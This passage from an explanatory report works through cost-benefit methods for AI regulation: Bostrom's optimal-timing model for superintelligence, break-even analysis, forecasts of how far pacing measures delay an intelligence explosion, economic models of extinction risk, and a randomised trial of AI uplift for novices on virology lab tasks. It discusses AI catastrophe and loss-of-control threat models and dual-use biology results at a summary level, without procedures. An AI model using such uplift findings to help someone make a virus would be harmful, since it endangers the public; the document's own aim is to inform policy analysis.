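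deaths from delay = deaths a day × days of delay × share of deaths that AI would prevent

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths and a rule delays it by 30 days, the delay results in 510,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI would prevent 1% and the rule delays it by one day, the figure is 1,700. The death rate is well known, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed share of deaths prevented and the assumed length of the delay.

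The relevant delay is in treatments reaching patients. A rule that holds back a chatbot for a month may not delay treatments at all, and a rule in one country may have little effect if researchers elsewhere continue. Another Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI could end. The formula leaves out those deaths and counts only the ones that faster AI would prevent.

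### A 97% chance of extinction as the break-even point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his earlier work on extinction risk, includes both sides in a calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

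(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%. The table shows how this break-even risk changes with the assumptions, one at a time. All but the first row are calculated by hand, using Bostrom's formulas where they apply.

| Assumption | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's main case | 97% |
| A safe superintelligence has a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise changes nothing | 77% |
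| The same with a 1% chance | 25% |
| It adds only 20 years of life | 33% |
| People value each future year of life 3% less than the year before | 44% |

The 97% therefore depends heavily on assuming that people would live very long lives and would value the distant years as highly as the next few.

Launching now or never aren't the only options. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the danger every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. In his basic model, his formula for the best waiting time means launching once the risk has fallen to

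risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 10.5% and the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone is 18.6%. Starting from a 20% risk, people should wait only eight months.

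This result relies on a death rate that is much too high for the near future. It assumes a constant 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The wait would be closer to ten years after allowing for the rise in the death rate as the people now alive grow older.

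If a year of safety work cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, waiting that year before building superintelligence prevents about 165 million expected deaths. Waiting leads to at most 62 million deaths, which assumes that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died that year.

In Bostrom's later models, the recommended wait is longer if people value future years less or are reluctant to gamble with their lives, and shorter if quality of life would improve greatly. He also suggests that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system, which in many of his scenarios makes a pause of months or a few years worthwhile at that stage. He advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to slow down before using it widely. These models keep the 2.5% death rate in most cases, so they too tend to overstate the harm of waiting.

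### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations. If they count, extinction is far worse than Bostrom's model implies, because it also prevents every later life. But a delay harms only the people who die before the launch, since everyone born afterwards can still benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that he set this perspective aside for later work.

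Haggstrom also argues that the model counts people's well-being but not most of their preferences. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people might want to hurry for their parents'. His argument doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue.

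The calculation also leaves out consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's main analogy is risky surgery, but a patient who chooses surgery accepts the danger for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would accept it for everyone.

In a note above an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The paper says that it does not imply any particular policy, and it lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as starting too early, pushing the work into secret or military programmes, or becoming permanent. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will take the calculation literally anyway. Even then, it would give them no general argument against AI rules, because in the model a rule that speeds up safety research without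 delaying the launch increases life expectancy.

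## How does a harm estimate become a verdict for or against a rule?

Knowing AI's expected harm and a rule's cost is not enough to judge the rule, because no rule prevents all of the harm. The calculation also needs the rule's effectiveness, which is the share of the harm that it would prevent:

net benefit = (harm without the rule × share prevented) − cost of the rule

Supporters of a rule often leave this share out and cite the whole harm as if the rule would remove it.

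### The break-even point

When nobody knows how effective a rule will be, an analyst can ask how effective it would have to be. Break-even analysis sets the net benefit to zero and solves for the unknown share:

share needed = cost ÷ (expected deaths × value per death)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, it has to prevent about 114 expected deaths a year to break even. His bioterrorism scenario adds 12,000 deaths a year, so the rule breaks even if it cuts that added risk by about 1%. If the added risk is ten times smaller, the rule has to cut it by about 10%.

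| Expected added deaths a year | Share to prevent, at $8.75 million per death | At $3 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | Cannot break even |
| 1,200 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 12,000 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If a rule could plausibly remove a fifth of the risk, the verdict is the same whether the true figure is 12,000 deaths or 4,000, but if the figure could be as low as 120, the verdict depends on which estimate is right.

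Effectiveness is usually the product of several shares. Suppose a law covers the companies whose models account for half of the risk, 80% of them comply, and the required safeguard stops 30% of attackers. The law then prevents 12% of the harm. If two thirds of the attackers it stops can switch to a model outside the law, it prevents only 4%. A 4% reduction would still be enough in the row for 12,000 deaths but not in the row for 1,200.

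A rule can more than break even and still be a worse choice than a less expensive one. The 12,000 deaths in Righetti's estimate amount to a loss of $105 billion a year. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents 20% of them has a net benefit of $20 billion. A stricter rule that costs $15 billion and prevents 30% also passes the break-even test easily, but its net benefit is only $16.5 billion, because it costs $14 billion more and prevents only $10.5 billion more in losses.

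A result from computer security puts a limit on spending of this kind. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains in applying the result to AI agents. The limit is easy to derive if each extra dollar removes a constant fraction of the remaining loss. When the first dollar prevents *z* dollars of loss,

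best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(z) ÷ z

which peaks at 37% when *z* is about 2.7. A highly effective measure needs less money (at *z* = 100, the best spending is under 5% of the loss), and one with *z* below 1 deserves none. The limit fails for protection that does nothing until it is complete. If a $90 billion project would remove a $100 billion loss and half the project would remove none of it, the whole $90 billion is worth spending.

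### What US guidance asks for

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of rules. The 2003 version is in force because a January 2025 executive order withdrew a 2023 revision. For rules with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, the office asks agencies to give probability distributions for the uncertain inputs. If the science is too weak for that, agencies may present separate scenarios without stating how likely each one is.

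The circular also asks for break-even analysis when an important benefit hasn't been quantified. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism because it can estimate the damage from an attack more easily than the chance of one. The circular doesn't bind Congress, state legislatures or companies, so no one had to apply it to SB 53.

### How much does a six-week delay achieve?

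In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

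The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for such waiting periods are much larger. He assumes that companies apply the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he also makes what he calls the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

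Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using the newest model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example of a company today, that share is 64%.

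The last column below is a hand calculation that assumes, as in the discussion of Bostrom's model, that a year of safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | 0.07% |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | 0.4% |
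| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Superintelligence | 1.1% |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | Superintelligence | 3.6% |
| 60-to-90-day wait (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3–4% |
| 15% limit on computing power (Larsen and Dean) | 1 year | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | 10% |

The final column counts only the time gained. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the files that contain the trained model). If better security prevents a theft, the benefit could be far greater than that of gaining two or three days. The AI Futures figure therefore estimates how much the measure slows AI down, and citing it as the reduction in risk would be a mistake.

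The delays depend on the structure of the model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler one, in which progress requires ever more computing power for experiments. If computing power grows half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete also grows half as fast. That model rules out an explosion in AI progress driven by better software alone, which is what the AI Futures group is trying to delay.

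The verdict on a rule also depends on the estimate's inputs. A rule against using the newest model for research achieves little if that model barely helps, and estimates of how much AI helps vary. In a timelines update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster's median estimate is that AI already speeds up coding by a factor of two, with a rough lower bound of 1.04. Anthropic staff gave an average of four in an internal survey. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the group's forecasts predict progress that is too fast. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied.

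Even under a limit on pretraining, later stages of training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). Companies would also accumulate unused discoveries during the limit, so progress could jump once it ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal, because a jump would do net harm only if it outweighed the time gained beforehand.

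A larger disagreement about effectiveness underlies these figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Two people who accept the same probability of catastrophe without a rule could still disagree about the rule because they disagree about how much it would reduce that probability.

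### Risk aversion and the size of an acceptable gamble

Economists have tried to work out how much danger people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society can stop using it at any time. It should stop when

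value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Jones starts the left side at 6, which means a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra goods.

How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, written γ. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. At γ = 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Solving the equation by hand gives these results:

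| Risk aversion | Years before stopping | Total risk of extinction accepted | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 1.3 |

The assumptions about AI are the same in every row. At γ = 2, a year at today's level of consumption has a value of 6 in the model's units, and a year of unlimited consumption has a value of 7. Even limitless wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Jones notes that his cautious results also hold for a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive, if how good life can get has an upper limit like this one.

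Jones finds that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lengthens lives, even when people are highly risk-averse, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra goods do. Bostrom's calculation, which assumes very long lives, justifies such high risks for the same reason.

### How much should a country spend on reducing the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what protection is worth. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of a year's output, though he doubts that this was the right amount. His formula for the share of income *s* to spend is

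s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000), the right side is 1.8%. The calculation counts only people alive today.

In Jones's full model, each extra dollar of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. When Jones varies the inputs across simulations, the average is above 8%. The cases where he finds spending isn't worthwhile are mainly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

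Converting these percentages to dollars casts doubt on them, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs about $88,000 a person and, under the model's assumptions, lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to about 0.67%. That is about $27 million for each expected death prevented, well above the $10 million at which Jones values a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption and spending as a share of income over ten years, then compares the two without converting them. Putting both in ten-year units cuts the value of life relative to spending to a tenth. In the main case, the first dollar of protection then returns 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simple formula's result falls from 1.8% to about 0.18%.

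With the same correction, spending on protection is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Optimal spending in the model is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Under these assumptions about effectiveness, very large spending is therefore still justified for people who accept those probabilities, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

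Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, believes (1% in their model). But they compare a world with the risk to a world with none, and assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year. The 10% is therefore the value of complete safety in a very rich future, and would justify spending that much on a particular programme only if the programme removed the whole risk.

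### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Jones cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley for the point that large spending can be justified without appealing to the interests of future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they argue that the US government could lower the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. The money would fund work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

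Lowering the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for about 330 million Americans would prevent 330,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $3.3 trillion, about eight times the programme's cost. The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.012 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for using this method. A policy that gave full weight to all future people would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide on road safety and pollution. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis, they argue, would be acceptable in a democracy and would achieve most of what people concerned with the far future want.

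Shulman and Thornley's case relies on a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment about programmes that mostly don't exist yet. In Jones's main case, the same reduction would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or $9 trillion. Both analyses value a life at roughly the same amount, but their estimates of what the reduction would cost differ more than twentyfold, which alone is enough to turn a clear pass on a cost-benefit test into a fail. Shulman and Thornley's figure is more plausible for the first steps, since little money has gone into such work and the cheapest measures are still available. It is much less certain how long further spending would keep reducing risk at that rate.

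### When the tail decides the total

A 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, two thirds of the increase in Righetti's scenario. Yet no one could tell a probability that small from 1 in 10 million. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would add 80,000 expected deaths a year and outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that the expected loss can even be infinite. His "dismal theorem", written about climate change, requires a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases, and a measure of well-being that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

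Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with each disaster ten times worse and ten times less likely than the last. With γ = 2, the harm from each is roughly its probability divided by the fraction of consumption that remains, which is 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01 for the first and 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01 for the second. Every further disaster adds another 0.01, so the total has no limit, and society should give up almost anything to escape the risk.

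William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under these special conditions. The total is finite if consumption can't fall below some minimum or if the harm of losing everything is finite. In the example, a floor at a hundredth of today's consumption gives a total of 0.021, and a floor at a millionth gives 0.061. Robert Pindyck added that with such a limit, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

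Weitzman accepted that no society would pay an infinite amount, and he discussed a limit based on the value of a statistical life. But he argued that the answer then depends on the limit, about which there is hardly any evidence.

The loss from extinction is finite if only living people count. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. The dismal theorem therefore gives no reason to ban AI at any cost, though it is a good reason for analysts to report separately how much of an estimate comes from the tail. The same applies to estimates of a rule's cost, because a small chance that the rule permanently prevents a cure for ageing could also dominate them.

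Critics often compare arguments from tiny risks to Pascal's wager. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer. In Bostrom's version, "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger promises his victim an immense future reward in return for the victim's wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always make the reward large enough to outweigh that doubt. By the same logic, anyone who names a large enough disaster could justify any rule.

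The comparison is weak against someone who believes in a 5% or even a 1% risk, because people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. It is stronger against a single measure. A law that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.999% has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it. That is still 80,000 lives saved in expectation, counting only people now alive, so the argument for the law doesn't depend on a fantastically large reward.

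Some philosophers would treat any probability below a certain cutoff as zero. The result then depends on how an analyst divides up the risk. A 1% chance of extinction over a century is about 1 in 3.6 million per day, so an analyst who assessed each day separately with a cutoff of 1 in a million would ignore the risk for the whole century. A workable cutoff would have to apply to the whole risk that a policy addresses.

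### Counting people who are not yet born

Counting future generations can make the harm estimate vastly larger. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. On these figures, almost any rule that might reduce the risk is worth its cost, but almost any objection that the rule might make extinction slightly more likely carries similar weight against it.

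Discounting reduces the weight given to future harms and benefits. US guidance from 2003 uses yearly rates of 3% and 7% for costs and benefits expressed in money, and suggests also testing a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. At 3%, a benefit a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same benefit today, and at 7% it counts for less than an eight-hundredth. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later, but accept a discount for the chance that humanity will have died out by then.

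The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much that chance matters. In the simplest model of his *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*, whatever *r* is. With a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. Lowering this century's risk to 18% raises that to 4.1. The gain is a tenth of a century, because later dangers would probably end humanity soon anyway. People who believe that extinction risk is high and will stay high therefore have less reason than they think to put an astronomical value on reducing it.

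The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Humanity can then expect to last 800 centuries, and lowering this century's risk to 18% adds 20 centuries, 200 times the gain in the first version. Many people who worry about AI hold a view like this. They think that AI systems, once people have learned to control them, would help manage other dangers. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown why the risk should fall so far and stay low for so long.

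The idea of a passing "time of perils" can also support arguments against caution. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could be better, because a richer society would spend more on safety and get through the dangerous period sooner.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad objects to calculations like the one with 10^16 lives. A future that large would take about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, existential risk would have to average below about two in a million per century. Even an improvement of a millionth of a percentage point over a billion years therefore requires near-perfect safety in almost every century, while a rule passed today mainly affects the next few decades.

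Thorstad's objections lower the value assigned to future generations, though not to zero. They don't change how much the deaths of people now alive count, so they don't weaken Shulman and Thornley's case.

### Choosing without a probability

Decision theorists have also proposed rules for choosing without probabilities. The figures in this invented example are yearly totals, in billions of dollars, of each policy's cost plus the harm that remains under it.

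| Policy | If the danger is low | If the danger is high | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Moderate rule | 5 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Strict rule | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

*Maximin* means choosing the policy with the least bad worst result, here the strict rule. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, here the moderate rule. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same level of danger. Having no rule has a maximum regret of $70 billion, because it costs that much more than the strict rule when the danger is high.

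Someone who minimised expected cost would choose no rule if the chance of high danger were below about 8%, the moderate rule if it were between about 8% and 62.5%, and the strict rule if it were higher. A very rough probability would therefore be enough to decide here. They would reject the moderate rule only if they were fairly confident that the chance was outside that middle range.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is usually a poor guide. It ignores how unlikely the worst result is and how much people give up to avoid it. In daily life, for example, it would rule out crossing a road. But he finds it reasonable when an outcome would be truly catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and removing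 the worst one doesn't require giving up too much.

The last condition concerns cost. If the strict rule cost $99 billion a year, it would still rank above no rule under maximin, because it would save $1 billion in the worse case. Sunstein also warns that precaution can create catastrophic risks of its own. Suppose the table had a third column for a world in which a rival country overtakes the one that adopts the rule, with totals of 20, 25 and 120. The strict rule would then have the worst result in the table, and the moderate rule would rank first under maximin. Maximin needs no probabilities, but its verdict depends on which worlds the analyst lists.

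Evidence can help decide how bad such a column should be. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American AI slowed down, they would have less to copy, so America might keep more of its lead than people assume. Limits on computing power would still shrink that lead.

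Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take an approach close to minimax regret. They recommend "low-regret" steps that prepare the US government to slow AI research if the danger becomes serious, and that would do little damage if it doesn't.

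## Can an estimate be tested before a catastrophe happens?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check a probability against, but parts of an estimate can be tested long before any disaster. An experiment can measure one of the inputs, and forecasters can predict the result beforehand. Some old forecasts of similar dangers can already be checked because the dates they covered have passed. Governments can also ask insurers, who price rare losses, to work through a written scenario.

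### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Righetti's bioterrorism estimate depends heavily on how many people without laboratory training could make a virus with AI's help. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran a randomised trial on a closely related question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), on which Righetti is a senior author, reports the results. The researchers assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

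Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

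Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results on individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

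Righetti's main scenario assumed that AI would raise science graduates' success rate by ten percentage points. A hand calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference between the groups, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not raise success that much on these tasks. Raising laboratory success in his baseline by a factor of 1.32 for everyone except PhDs increases the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.18%. The ends of the interval give 0.15% and 0.22%.

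That result is useful, but it covers only one input and one generation of models. The trial did not include biology PhDs, who account for about three quarters of Righetti's baseline risk. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could take longer.

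### Better advice from newer models

Tests on a computer show a much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who used these results would more than triple the success rate, while the laboratory trial suggests an increase of about a third.

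Part of the gap comes from how people used the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Righetti warns in a post for the AI testing organisation METR (2026) that such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it. It may therefore understate what people could do with more practice or better tools built around the same model.

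Timing is another difficulty, as Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and he would like to see a new one about every six months. Until another trial is run, the records from this one offer some evidence about newer models. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks.

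A later analysis re-examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces, a step that needs only a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right pieces. Many had also asked for wrong pieces, however, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

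Bad advice was therefore a bigger obstacle than it had seemed, and lack of manual skill was a smaller one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because those who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory. But the gap is still a good reason not to use the 2025 result as an estimate for current models. Only another trial can show whether better advice would help more people complete the task.

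### Who predicted the result?

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
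| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who know the work best. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the ranking depends on what one compares. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success 1.33 times as likely, almost exactly the pooled estimate from the trial. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but they may have judged better how much AI would help them.

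Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the result and answered again. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own counts, 26 people (40%) lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. These counts don't support the statement in the institute's summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly.

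The respondents who predicted the trial's results most accurately did not share a view of the danger it was meant to help estimate. The 15 with the best forecasts had originally put the risk of an outbreak at a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold difference.

Respondents' forecasts for future trials are hard to reconcile with their first answers. The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. For an imagined 2026 trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk was 0.7%. In a model like Righetti's, the risk depends on how many people can succeed with AI, so two nearly equal success rates should give similar risks. Respondents may instead have reacted to the fivefold gap between the imagined groups. If so, a risk forecast can depend on how an experiment's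 result is expressed as well as on the result itself.

### The record of earlier forecasts

In 2005 the office of Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, surveyed national security experts about weapons of mass destruction. Their answers implied a 50% chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world within five years. No nuclear attack followed, and no biological or radiological attack with mass casualties. The survey is weaker evidence against expert warnings than it looks, though people who distrust such warnings can reasonably cite it.

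Whether a forecast came true can depend on how the event is defined. Insurgents in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, so a forecast of any chemical attack would have come true. Even with a clear definition, a single outcome is weak evidence, because an event with a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time. Suppose that in 2005 a sceptic had put the chance of an attack within five years at 5%, against the experts' 50%. Five years without an attack had a 95% chance of happening if the sceptic was right and a 50% chance if the experts were, so the absence of an attack would favour the sceptic by less than two to one.

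A longer period would be more informative. If the risk was steady, the experts' forecast implied about a 13% chance of an attack each year, and the chance of 20 years without one would be only 6%. But the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, so the result of the longer test depends on whether attacks by states count.

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. A 2025 follow-up found that, across four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. It happened in July 2025. After the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute also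 noted that AI's test scores were rising faster than most forecasters had expected.

So forecasters have underestimated how well AI does on written tests and overestimated how well novices do when they use it in a laboratory. No single correction, such as doubling every forecast, would fix both errors.

The superforecasters also gave the lower probabilities of extinction. Their underestimates of AI progress would imply that these probabilities are too low as well only if expecting slow progress was the reason for them. But the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises gave a low risk mainly because they expected people to stay in control of advanced AI, and test scores are little evidence of whether they are right about that.

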